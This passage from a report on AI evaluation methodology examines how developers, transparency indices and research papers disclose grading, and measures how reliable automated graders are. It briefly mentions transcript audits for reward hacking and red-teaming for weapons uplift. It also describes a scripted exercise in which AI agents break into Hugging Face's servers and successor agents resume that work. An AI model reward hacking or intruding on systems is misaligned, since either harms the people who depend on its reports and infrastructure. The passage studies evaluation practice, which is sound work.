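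The paper does not report how often the two analysts agreed before the group meeting, although STREAM itself asks evaluators with human graders to provide an agreement statistic. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the two analysts nearly always read a report the same way or the group had to argue to reach consensus on the final ratings. Reed and colleagues also give their impression that model reporting has become more detailed over time, but three reports from a single season could not demonstrate this.

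### Examples from 2026

The more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff summarised the tests in each company's documents to help its reviewers. The staff stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the summaries cover Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but no models released since.

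The examples below are illustrations, not an audit. The institute prepared its notes for people assessing risk management. A dash means that the notes do not give the detail, though the developer's own report may.

| Model and test | Scoring method | Attempts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7: exploiting 50 categories of crash in the Firefox browser | 0, 0.5 or 1, with half credit for a partial exploit | 5 per category | Other Claude models |
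| Claude Opus 4.7: red-teaming by 9 biology and 2 chemistry experts | Rubrics for uplift and feasibility | — | — |
| GPT-5.5: professional-level hacking challenges | Success in at least one of 12 attempts | 16 per challenge | Other models |
| GPT-5.5: troubleshooting 52 laboratory protocols, with 3 questions on each | — | — | 12 people with PhDs |
| GPT-5.5: safeguards against biological misuse | Rubrics based on OpenAI's classification of biological risks | — | — |
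| Gemini 3.1 Pro: 50 cyber challenges, 12 of them hard | — | — | Other Gemini models |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: open-ended questions about chemical, biological and other weapons | "Holistic, expert-led decision-making" | — | — |

The cyber entries are the most specific about how grades are turned into a score. For hacking challenges, OpenAI reports pass@12, an estimate of the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, based on 16 attempts per challenge. If GPT-5.5 solved a challenge once in those 16, a random selection of 12 attempts would include the success 75% of the time, so the challenge would score 0.75, compared with about 0.06 if all 16 attempts were averaged. For CVE-Bench, another cyber test, OpenAI reports the single-attempt success rate over three runs. The two percentages appear in the same part of the report but measure different things, so comparing them directly doesn't show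 which test was harder for the model.

Anthropic gives half credit for partial browser exploits, so different results can produce the same score. A model that gained partial control on every attempt would score 50%, as would one that achieved a full exploit half the time and nothing otherwise, though the second would be far more useful to an attacker. Readers can infer this ambiguity from the published scoring levels, but they would need separate counts of partial and full exploits to resolve it.

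Summaries of a report can also omit details. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the institute lists Claude Opus 4.7's scoring method as pass@10 but gives its result as 96% at pass@1. Anthropic may have averaged ten attempts per challenge, which would explain both labels, but a reader of the summary cannot be sure. The result would be much weaker if 96% meant at least one success in ten tries.

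OpenAI's laboratory test has 156 questions, and the institute lists the 80th-percentile expert's score, used as a human comparison, as 36.4%. The comparison group had only 12 people, so that percentile falls between the third- and fourth-best performers, and replacing one or two people could change the score noticeably. Readers can see how fragile the figure is because OpenAI disclosed the size of the group.

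The summaries give much less detail about grading for tests that require a judgement about free text. For the expert red-teaming of Claude Opus 4.7, the institute reports what the rubrics covered and how many experts there were, but not how many of them scored the same conversation or how often they agreed. The institute also mentions a comparison with "expert scoring" among Anthropic's biological tests, which could mean that experts took a test themselves or that they marked the model's answers. Only marking the model's answers would validate an automated grader.

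The phrase about Gemini's open-ended questions, "expert-led decision-making", is similarly ambiguous. It might describe how specialists graded the answers, or how they weighed the results as a whole before deciding that the model was below the company's threshold.

Safety tests depend heavily on the grader, who often has to decide whether a partly helpful answer to a dangerous request counts as a failure. The institute's note on OpenAI's safeguard tests says what the rubrics were based on but not who applied them. For Anthropic, it lists audits of transcripts for reward hacking, plus manual reports and an automated scan of transcripts for other failures. It doesn't record how many of the scan's findings a person checked, or how many failures the scan missed in a hand-read sample. Its summary of Google DeepMind's chemical, biological and cyber tests covers capabilities but has no comparable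 entry on grading refusals or safeguards.

Readers may also need more than one document. The institute's account of Gemini 3.1 Pro's tests draws partly on Google DeepMind's safety report for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic and OpenAI released the versions they had tested, but Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety evaluations. It described the changes, and readers have to judge whether they could have affected the scores.

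*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's conclusions about a later model's chemical and biological risks, describes another case of a developer reusing tests across reports. Anthropic was assessing whether the model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for this was an RNA design task introduced in Anthropic's May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8. They urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more evaluations with people and commission independent risk assessments. A company that reuses a test can help readers by repeating how it scores the answers or stating that the method has not changed.

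These examples all come from the three companies with the most documentation. The institute found no details of chemical or biological risk evaluations for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, so questions about rubrics and graders do not yet arise for them. Z.ai did publish a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but presented it as a measure of ability without connecting it to any risk assessment.

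### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

Two widely cited indices rate AI companies more broadly, and readers might expect them to cover how evaluations are graded. Researchers at Stanford and other universities first published the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. It gives a company one point for each item of information it discloses about its flagship model, up to 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on subjects from training data and water use to whistleblower protection.

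About ten of the hundred indicators concern evaluations:

- whether the developer evaluated capabilities and risks before release and published the results, and whether it measured the effect of its safeguards (3 indicators);
- whether it published code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat each of those evaluations (3);
- whether outside parties evaluated the model, and who they were (2);
- how far the training data overlapped with the capability tests (1);
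- what thresholds the developer set for risk (1).

None of the one-line definitions mentions a rubric, a grader's identity or qualifications, agreement between graders, or the validation of an automated grader. The three reproducibility indicators come closest to covering these. Code would normally show how an evaluator combined repeated attempts and treated invalid answers, and the prompts might include the instructions to an automated grader. But an evaluator could publish the code and prompts without saying whether anyone had compared the automated grades with those of experts.

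Wan and colleagues found that companies generally disclosed a wide range of evaluations, but said little about their methods and gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. These findings agree with those of Reed and colleagues, and draw on a larger sample and a wider range of tests. The two projects are not fully independent, because Rishi Bommasani is an author of both STREAM and the index, and Wan and colleagues cite STREAM as a source for their evaluation indicators.

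The index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), states that the indicators changed for the first time in 2025 and that the team made several of them harder to satisfy. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI also joined the index, with scores between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

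Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a transparency report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. Companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so some of the lost points may reflect companies putting less effort into the index.

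Some of the decline was real, since Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. Their example is AI21 Labs, which gave figures for training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. That example does not concern evaluations, however, and the fall in the average does not show whether developers became more or less open about grading, because a company could lose every point on evaluation and still score about 90.

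### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's index rates safety practices as well as disclosure. Six of its 37 indicators concern risk assessment: tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, independent review of safety evaluations, external testing before release, and rewards for finding vulnerabilities. The elicitation indicator's definition includes how openly companies disclose their strategy. The independent review indicator covers whether outside experts verify the quality and accuracy of a developer's evaluations, which could include checking the grading. But none of the six short definitions mentions scoring rules, rubrics or graders.

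Four more indicators use companies' results on public safety benchmarks as evidence about present harms. For these, the index relies on other evaluators' scores, so its results depend on how those evaluators chose to grade.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment. The reviewers criticised the near absence of independent review, and the institute reported that Google DeepMind's model reports were slightly less detailed than the other two companies'. This is the closest thing in the index to a comparison of grading documentation, and the shared C+ does not reflect the difference.

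A low grade may mean that a company tests poorly or that it publishes little about good tests. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell which, because companies control what they disclose and it must assume their official reports are truthful. Indices that count disclosures can give high scores to poor tests that are well documented. Reuel and colleagues, whose software measures how completely evaluators document their results, warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a rigorous evaluation.

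Outsiders can inspect only part of the institute's own grading. The institute publishes the evidence given to its seven reviewers, its scale for converting letter grades into numbers, and its method of averaging. Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise and chose how much weight to give each indicator within them. The institute kept their individual grades confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether a C+ came from reviewers who all gave roughly that grade or from a split between much higher and lower ones.

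## What research papers and public score records disclose

Three model reports can show which grading details developers leave out, but not how often evaluators in general do so. To estimate that, auditors have checked hundreds of research papers and about 102,000 published scores against fixed lists of questions. At that scale, they mostly recorded only whether a document gives a detail, whereas Reed and colleagues also judged whether the detail was sufficient. Little of the material comes from developers' tests for dangerous capabilities, so the omission rates may not apply to those tests.

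### How benchmarks score answers

The scoring method determines which details a reader needs. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, counted how often benchmark designers use each method. They started with 46,114 papers that six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for language-model benchmarks reduced these to 2,189, an AI model narrowed them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

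Exact matching was part of the scoring in 81.3% of the benchmarks and the only method in 40.7%. Designers used a softer match that allows partial credit in 20.9%, an automated grader in 17.1%, and human ratings in 13.0%. The shares overlap because many benchmarks combine methods. An automated grader was the only method in 3.1%, and human ratings were the only method in 1.8%.

These figures describe designers' methods but don't measure how much the designers disclosed. For instance, the reviewers noted that a benchmark used human ratings, but their count does not show how many designers described the raters. Two other findings are closer to measures of disclosure. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% included a comparison with people. Readers of the other papers lack this information, either because the designers never produced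 it or because they left it out.

Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers and agreed moderately, with a mean kappa of 0.524 over 30 questions. This version of kappa corrects for chance slightly differently from Cohen's. Because agreement was only moderate, small differences between the percentages are weak evidence. The sample ends in 2024, and automated graders may have become more common since.

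### What papers disclose about automated graders

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audits papers that use an automated grader to compare AI systems. Five search queries, fixed before reading began, returned 628 arXiv preprints from 2024 to 2026. Anand drew 320 at random, and an AI model successfully coded 312, of which 227 reported such a comparison. The abstract's "audit of 628" papers therefore refers to the pool, not the number coded. For each detail, the model had to quote a passage as evidence or answer that the paper did not state it, and it was not allowed to infer anything.

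| Detail in the paper | Share of 227 papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the automated grader | 91.2% | 207 |
| Number of items | 70.0% | 159 |
| Any uncertainty (interval, standard deviation or test) | 45.8% | 104 |
| Version of the grader | 38.8% | 88 |
| Whether the evaluators repeated the evaluation | 19.8% | 45 |
| Control for the order in which the grader saw the answers | 15.9% | 36 |

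The last column follows from the percentages and helps to resolve a discrepancy in the paper. The caption of Anand's table of rates gives the number of papers as 92, but the text gives 227. All six percentages correspond to whole numbers of papers out of 227, and none does out of 92. Two rates from an earlier draw of 120 papers do fit 92 (19 of 92 is 20.7%, and 42 of 92 is 45.7%), so that number is probably left over from the earlier draw.

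Nearly all the papers name the grader, but fewer than half of those give its version. Anyone repeating the grading would often have to guess which of several models with the same name to use.

About one paper in five (19.8%, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 15% to 25%) states whether the evaluators ran the test more than once. Anand considers this rate an upper bound because the coding also counted papers that repeated the grading only to swap the order of the answers.

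A grader that compares two answers side by side may favour whichever comes first. The 15.9% rate probably understates the share of evaluators who control for order where it could matter, because the denominator is all 227 papers, including those whose graders score one answer at a time and so have no order to control. Of the 157 improvements that Anand extracted from these papers, 53 were win rates, which come from side-by-side comparisons, and at least 60 were scores on a scale.

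An AI model coded the papers, so the rates depend on how accurately it read them. One person coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers or quotations, and 88.0% of the person's codes matched the model's (Cohen's kappa 0.73). The codes for whether a paper named the grader matched in all 30 papers, and those for repetition differed in only one (kappa 0.89). Agreement was lower on uncertainty (kappa 0.65), and Anand's abstract gives the rate for uncertainty as a range of 46% to 67%.

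The person and the model agreed least on the grader's version (0.45). The person found a version in 73% of the 30 papers and the model found one in 53%, because the person accepted looser descriptions. The person found the number of items in all 30 papers, and the model found it in 26. The published rates for versions and items may therefore be too low, but the rate for repetition looks sound.

Using a different coder could also have changed that rate. A second AI model, from another family and with a differently worded prompt, agreed only moderately with the first on repetition (kappa 0.47). The two models estimated 15% and 29%, and the human check supported the lower figure. Anand had earlier tried two programs that searched for fixed word patterns, but abandoned them because they confused repeated training runs with repeated evaluation runs.

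*Autorubric* (2026), which introduces software for grading with rubrics, describes the techniques that make automated grading more reliable as scattered across papers under inconsistent names, which makes them harder to search for. These techniques include combining several graders, correcting for answer order, and letting a grader abstain. Evaluators also apply them unevenly, so a paper that never mentions abstention may describe an evaluation that didn't allow it.

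Of the 227 papers, 146 give both the grader's name and the number of items. Anand treats these two details as the minimum needed to estimate the smallest difference the test could detect. Readers of the other 81 papers cannot make that estimate.

Anand also checked whether better-documented improvements were more likely to exceed the estimated measurement error. Among 60 improvements on a numerical scale, 35 came from papers with both details, and 14 of these (40%) exceeded it, compared with 6 of the other 25 (24%). A gap of that size could easily arise by chance, and the check applied one benchmark's error estimate to results from many others. It gives at most weak support for treating disclosure as a sign of quality.

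The audit comes from a single-author preprint. Its codes and codebook are available only on request, so readers cannot directly check its rates against the underlying papers.

### Benchmarks with programs as graders

Programs that grade answers can also change between evaluations. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) mainly covers tests of agents, where the grader is often a program. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began the study after finding two scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software problems. The evaluators had run the model with different supporting software. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code repository, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which score to cite.

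The audit covers eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, static ones, in which a model answers questions without acting in an environment. One auditor reviewed each paper and its code repository once, scoring five fields as 0 if absent, 0.5 if partially disclosed and 1 if disclosed. Fields that did not apply were left out. A paper's overall score is the unweighted average of its remaining fields.

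| Field | What it includes | Eight agent papers | Four static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, choice of items, grader and its version | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | The software around the model: tools, stopping rule, test environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, randomness of output, number of attempts and how they combine | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens (the units of text a model processes), time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
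| Failure breakdown | Counts of failed tasks by cause | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

A failure breakdown matters for scoring because a total can lump wrong answers together with timeouts and software errors. Three of the twelve papers give a full breakdown. For example, the paper on AgentBench, a set of eight agent environments, reports how often models ran out of context, used an invalid format, attempted an invalid action or hit the task limit.

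Moghadasi and Ghaderi use "grader opacity" for papers that describe how a grader behaves without specifying which version produced the scores. The original SWE-bench paper has this gap. It explains that a model solves a problem if its code change applies and all the tests pass, but it gives no version for the dataset or the grading program. If someone later corrects a faulty test or changes the time limit for tests, the same code change could pass under one version and fail under another.

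AI models offered through an online service raise the same difficulty, because the provider can switch the model behind a name such as GPT-4o without notice. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore look for the date of the run. If a paper names its automated grader but gives neither version nor date, readers can't tell exactly which model did the grading.

The audit cannot show how common grader opacity is, because it does not score the grader's version separately. The version falls under benchmark identity, along with the choice of items and the treatment of partial credit. An agent paper could score 0.5 on that field by specifying the grader's version but leaving the choice of items unclear, or by doing the reverse.

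One person scored the papers, so the scores depend on where that person drew the line between partial and full disclosure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor could raise or lower two or three scores, and some of their own scoring seems inconsistent. Under their codebook, a paper discloses its inference settings if it names the sampling method and the number of attempts. The SWE-bench paper gives both but earned 0.5 because it does not name the software that ran one of its models, while the AgentBench paper earned 1 despite the same omission.

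The scoring of costs was also inconsistent. The paper on MBPP, a static programming test, scored 1 for reporting the computing power used in training. The SWE-bench paper reported this too, but scored 0 because it gave no cost for running the test.

Such decisions affect one paper's total more than the averages. Changing a single score by half a point moves an agent paper's total by 0.1, but moves the mean of all eight by little more than 0.01. Several corrections would therefore not close the gap between 0.38 and 0.66.

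The reason for the gap is less certain, though most of it comes from cost and benchmark identity. Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute part of it to the harness field, which applies only to agents. But the agent papers scored higher on that field than they did overall, and without it their mean would fall to 0.36.

The twelve papers are also not a representative sample. They are well known and they introduce benchmarks, whereas most published scores come from people who use a benchmark later. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the papers about how tests were run, and attribute every zero to an omission. For two agent papers, however, the auditor had only the abstract and the repository, because a web version of the full text failed to load. Both scored 0 for failure breakdown, though either might contain one in its main text.

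### What public score records contain

Auditors who work from collections of published scores face the same problem on a larger scale. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues applied their Evaluation Cards software to a collection of 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from testing software, leaderboards and direct contributions.

The software groups the results by model, benchmark and metric, which gives 50,461 records. It checks each record for two settings needed to run the test again: the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, it also checks for details such as the limits on the run. At least one of these basic fields was empty in 96.5% of the records. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

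Both settings are part of elicitation. A record could contain them and still omit the grader, the rubric and the pass mark, so the 96.5% does not measure how well evaluators document grading. The software can display an automated grader's configuration, but the headline figures do not include how often a record includes that configuration.

Reuel and colleagues also measured how completely the collection documents each benchmark, using 28 fields on subjects such as its goals, scoring and limitations. The median was 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the collection had results from both the developer and an outside party. On average, the developers' records included 0.0% of the basic fields needed for a re-run, and the outside parties' records included 16.6%.

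Conflicting scores are hard to explain when reports omit the evaluation settings. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, three organisations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The collection rarely allows such comparisons, because 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs have results from only one party. Scores from the developer alone were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

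The rate of conflicting scores depends on which results are compared. Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 7.2% of the pairs with results from several parties. The share rose to 51.9% when they counted only the 181 cases in which several organisations had scored the same metric. The 5% limit does not account for sampling error, so two sound evaluations on a small benchmark could differ by more than that by chance.

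### Missing fields and missing disclosures

Reuel and colleagues write on their project's website that they treat "every absent field as a claim not made". This is a reasonable rule for reading the collection because it stops readers from filling gaps with guesses. But an empty field does not mean that the evaluator withheld anything.

A setting may be missing from a public score record because the evaluator never noted it or kept it private. The evaluator may also have published it in an appendix or a code repository, while whoever created the record copied only the scores. A field can also be empty because it does not apply, for instance if a provider does not let users set the temperature.

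One record in the collection contains GPT-4o's scores on HELM, a suite of tests from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, but lists the version of the testing software as "unknown". The record comes from a published file of results, which may have left the version out, and Stanford may have published it elsewhere.

The low median completeness of 10.7% seems to result largely from missing documentation cards. Many of the 28 fields depend on these cards, which separate software writes from a benchmark's paper and online repositories. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matched card. The other 424 make up two-thirds of the total, so the median falls among them if benchmarks without cards are less complete. The figures for GPT-5 suggest that they are. Of the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, the 64 with cards were 93% complete and the rest 11%. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge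 and reasoning that has a card, has 26 of the 28 fields.

The 10.7% is therefore low mainly because most benchmarks in the collection have no card. Some of those benchmarks may be poorly documented. But if another 107 had received cards as complete as those in the GPT-5 example, just over half of the collection would have had one, and the median would have risen to around 90% even if no designer had published anything more.

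Some cards may be missing because the matching software failed to recognise the benchmark. In a check of 200 benchmark names, it identified 77.4% correctly. Even a complete card may leave out something important, because the software that writes the cards checks their content for accuracy but not for omissions.

The comparison of developers with outside parties is better designed, since both sides reported on the same models and benchmarks, but their results may have entered the collection by different routes. Testing software can export its settings together with the scores, whereas someone who copies scores from a developer's announcement has to look the settings up. An average of 0.0% over 180 pairs could reflect this difference as easily as a failure by every developer to disclose the settings. Checking would mean looking for the two settings in the developers' own documents for a sample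 of the pairs.

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the collection does not include every result, and that results outside it probably differ from those in it. The 96.5% figure is most reliable as a description of the records themselves. Someone who had only the collection could repeat very few of the tests.

### Disclosure rates by stage

Anand's rates can be compared with one another because they all cover the same 227 papers, although the rate for answer order applies to only some of them. Comparisons between audits are much less reliable. For example, Anand found that 45.8% of papers report uncertainty, and Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% use it, but this does not show that reporting improved. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers up to 2024 and counted those that used uncertainty to compare results. Anand reviewed papers from 2024 onwards that compare systems, and counted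 those that reported any interval, standard deviation or test.

The rates also do not measure how often papers explain how they treat refusals or invalid outputs, state a grader's qualifications, or give reasons for a risk conclusion.

| Stage | Figure | Source | What it measures | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 70.0% state the number | Anand | Disclosure in papers | Anand's other rates |
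| Elicitation | 3.5% have all the basic re-run fields | Reuel and colleagues | Fields in collected records | No other row |
| Elicitation, including how attempts combine | 0.56 for agent papers, 0.50 for static ones | Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Average score, not a share of papers | No other row |
| Grader | 91.2% name it, 38.8% give its version | Anand | Disclosure in papers | Anand's other rates |
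| Grader | 17.1% use an automated grader, 13.0% human ratings | Bean and colleagues | Practice, not disclosure | Each other only |
| Grader version, benchmark version and choice of items | 0.56 for agent papers, 1.00 for static ones | Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Average score, not a share of papers | No other row |
| Order of answers | 15.9% control for it | Anand | Disclosure in papers, some of which had no order to control | Anand's other rates, with caution |
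| Repetition | 19.8% state whether they repeated the evaluation | Anand | Disclosure in papers, as an upper bound | Anand's other rates |
| Uncertainty | 45.8% report any | Anand | Disclosure in papers | Anand's other rates |
| Uncertainty | 16.0% use it to compare results | Bean and colleagues | Practice | Not with Anand's 45.8% |
| Human comparison | 32.4% include one | Bean and colleagues | Practice | No other row |
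| Benchmark documentation | Median of 10.7% of fields | Reuel and colleagues | Mainly whether a card exists | No other row |

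## How much undisclosed grading choices change results

Many papers don't report the grader's version or whether the evaluators ran the test more than once. Such an omission misleads readers only if a different choice would have changed the result. Experimenters check this by keeping a set of answers fixed, changing one part of the grading, and measuring how much the results change. Most recent experiments of this kind test automated graders.

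### Why more items cannot offset one grader's preferences

Besides auditing papers, Anand collected about 350,000 grades. Forty-two systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) answered the questions in three public sets. Nine AI models graded every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, using one general rubric. Anand built a fourth set from questions on which systems' success varied widely, and tested a slightly different group of systems on it.

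Grades vary for several reasons, and Anand estimated how much each contributes:

- Systems differ in overall quality.
- Items differ in difficulty, and graders differ in harshness, both overall and on particular items.
- A system does better on some items than on others.
- A grader favours particular systems, beyond its general harshness and the systems' general quality.
- A grader favours a system on particular items.
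- The same grader gives the same answer a different grade on a second run.

If two systems answer the same items and face the same graders, difficulty and harshness affect both equally and cancel out of the difference between their scores. The other sources of error remain. With *V* for variance, *i* items, *g* graders and *r* runs, they add up to

error = *V*(system, item)/*i* + *V*(system, grader)/*g* + *V*(system, item, grader)/(*i* × *g*) + *V*(re-run)/(*i* × *g* × *r*).

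Two measures follow from the error:

reliability = *V*(system) / (*V*(system) + error)

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error)

Reliability is the share of the variance in systems' scores that would persist with other items and graders. It ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.8. The second formula includes a 2 because both scores contain error, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence.

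With one grader, adding items shrinks three of the four error terms towards zero but not the second, which is for the grader's preference among systems. If a grader prefers one system's prose style, it will do so on every question, so more questions give a more precise estimate of that preference but do not remove its effect on the scores.

Suppose the variance between systems is 0.04 and the variance from graders' preferences is 0.01. With one grader and unlimited items, reliability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80, and the smallest detectable difference is 1.96 × √0.02, or about 0.28 points. With two graders, the grader variance falls to 0.005, so reliability can reach 0.04/0.045, or about 0.89, and the smallest detectable difference can fall to 1.96 × √0.01, or about 0.20 points. A real test has a limited number of items, so its reliability is lower and its smallest detectable difference is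 larger.

Adding a second grader helps only to the extent that its preferences differ from the first one's. In a separate test with five open-weight models, Anand found that models from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as models from the same family. Two graders from the same family may therefore offer less protection than two from different families.

The formula also applies only to comparisons between systems. When an evaluator compares a score with a fixed threshold, such as the 60% in the laboratory test, the grader's general harshness no longer cancels out. A developer checking whether a model has crossed a risk threshold therefore faces an additional source of error.

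### Measured ceilings

Anand calls the highest reliability that one grader can reach with unlimited items the ceiling.

| Question set | Ceiling, nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders | Graders needed for 0.8 with 30 items (nine / six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |

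The nine graders include a deliberately weak model, an older model of the kind used in published papers, and a second copy of one grader, accessed through a different provider. Anand treats the six current models as the main result, because an evaluator assembling a panel today would choose from models like these. With those six, three of the four sets exceed 0.8. MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for testing chat models, is just below, at 0.798. Its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether a single current grader could reach 0.8 on this set.

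For one grader drawn from the panel of nine, the smallest detectable difference on MT-Bench is 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with all 80. Anand's variance estimates imply that it would still be about 0.47 with unlimited items. Anand also collected 17 improvements that papers had reported on MT-Bench. The median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below 0.54. Some of these improvements may still be real, because the 0.54 figure is based on the general rubric and a panel with weak and outdated members. A paper with a better grader or rubric could have detected smaller differences.

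By Anand's estimate, evaluators who calculate uncertainty from the items alone report margins that are too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

The rubric changes the ceiling too. Anand regraded MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own method, which uses a different prompt, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. On the 38 systems, 33 items and eight graders common to both tests, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. The ceiling for the six current graders is also 0.798, but this is a coincidence. The prompt, scale and reference answers changed together, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

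In Anand's data, prompt configurations within a model also accounted for 55.7% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench, compared with 26.1% on Arena-Hard and none on Anand's own set. A reader who sees two MT-Bench scores without their prompts could easily mistake a difference between prompts for a difference between models.

### Comparing answers in pairs

All those ceilings come from grading one answer at a time. Anand also asked four graders to choose between a system's answer and one from GPT-4o-mini, for 12 systems and 24 items. Each grader judged every pair twice in each order.

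The ceiling rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Graders apparently tend to agree on which of two answers is better even when they disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4. Part of the increase may come from the wide range of systems, which included models from 2023. Without the oldest models, the ceiling was between 0.954 and 0.974, still higher than any ceiling Anand measured for single answers.

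However, pairwise comparison is biased toward the answer shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, and for one system the gap reached 25 points. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was only 7.0 points. An evaluator who always shows the new system's answer first could therefore report an improvement of typical size where none exists.

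A high ceiling also doesn't guarantee that a test can detect small differences. Anand estimates that the smallest detectable difference is 10.1 points with one grader, both orders and 500 items. Reliability is high because the systems in the experiment differ widely, but two similar systems could still be hard to tell apart.

### A rulebook, free judgement and a panel

Epstein tested how much freedom a grader should have. He used nine scripted games about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The players take 378 actions and state each action's chance of success. The referee turns that chance into a target for a 20-sided die and may add points to the roll for good arguments. Epstein kept the actions and rolls fixed and changed only the referee.

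For example, a player claims a 60% chance and rolls a 10. Under the rulebook, the target is 9 and the player's arguments add 2 points, so the total of 12 succeeds. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decides the target itself, it sets it at 12 and adds no points, so the same roll fails.

Epstein compared two ways of using an AI referee. With an adjustable rulebook, the model starts from the rulebook's target and may change it within limits. With free judgement, the model sets the target itself. He reran each of the two models on the same actions, then compared them with each other.

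| Outcomes that changed | Adjustable rulebook | Free judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, re-run | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, re-run | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 replaced by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Change to expect from re-run noise alone | 4.4% | 14.7% |

The last row matters because two identical graders would still disagree as often as one grader disagrees with itself. Replacing Opus with Gemini under free judgement changed 17.5% of outcomes, only about 3 percentage points more than the expected noise. The excess is about the same with the adjustable rulebook, and nine games are too few to establish that it differs from zero. Greater freedom much more clearly reduced consistency, as the share of outcomes that changed on re-runs was 7 to 13 percentage points higher under free judgement.

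Epstein also tried a panel of four AI models from different developers, using the median of their views as the ruling. Under the rulebook, 271 actions passed (71.7%), and under the panel, 279 did (73.8%). The pass rate barely moved, but 40 individual outcomes changed, more than one in ten. These figures imply that 24 failures became passes and 16 passes became failures. Epstein did not re-run the panel, so some of the 40 changes may be noise.

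Changed outcomes matter most when a conclusion depends on few rulings. One of the exercise's published findings, that the next generation of agents resumed its predecessors' work, depends on 15 rulings. It held in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the number of games changed in every re-run. Another finding depends on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games in every referee's first run, though in one re-run it held in only eight.

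But the number of rulings does not fully predict how stable a finding is. A third finding rests on 11 rulings but changed less often than the one that rests on 15. Epstein presents the link between the number of rulings and stability as a hypothesis drawn from four findings.

Epstein has not yet tested whether rubric grading of AI work behaves the same way, so the percentages should not be applied to ordinary evaluations. The games have no correct rulings to check the referees against, so the experiment measures reliability but not validity. Epstein's consultancy designed the exercise and sells related services, and nobody else has repeated the experiment.

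### Repeated runs

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the task. About a third of the tasks produced the same verdict every time, but in 28% of them, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority.

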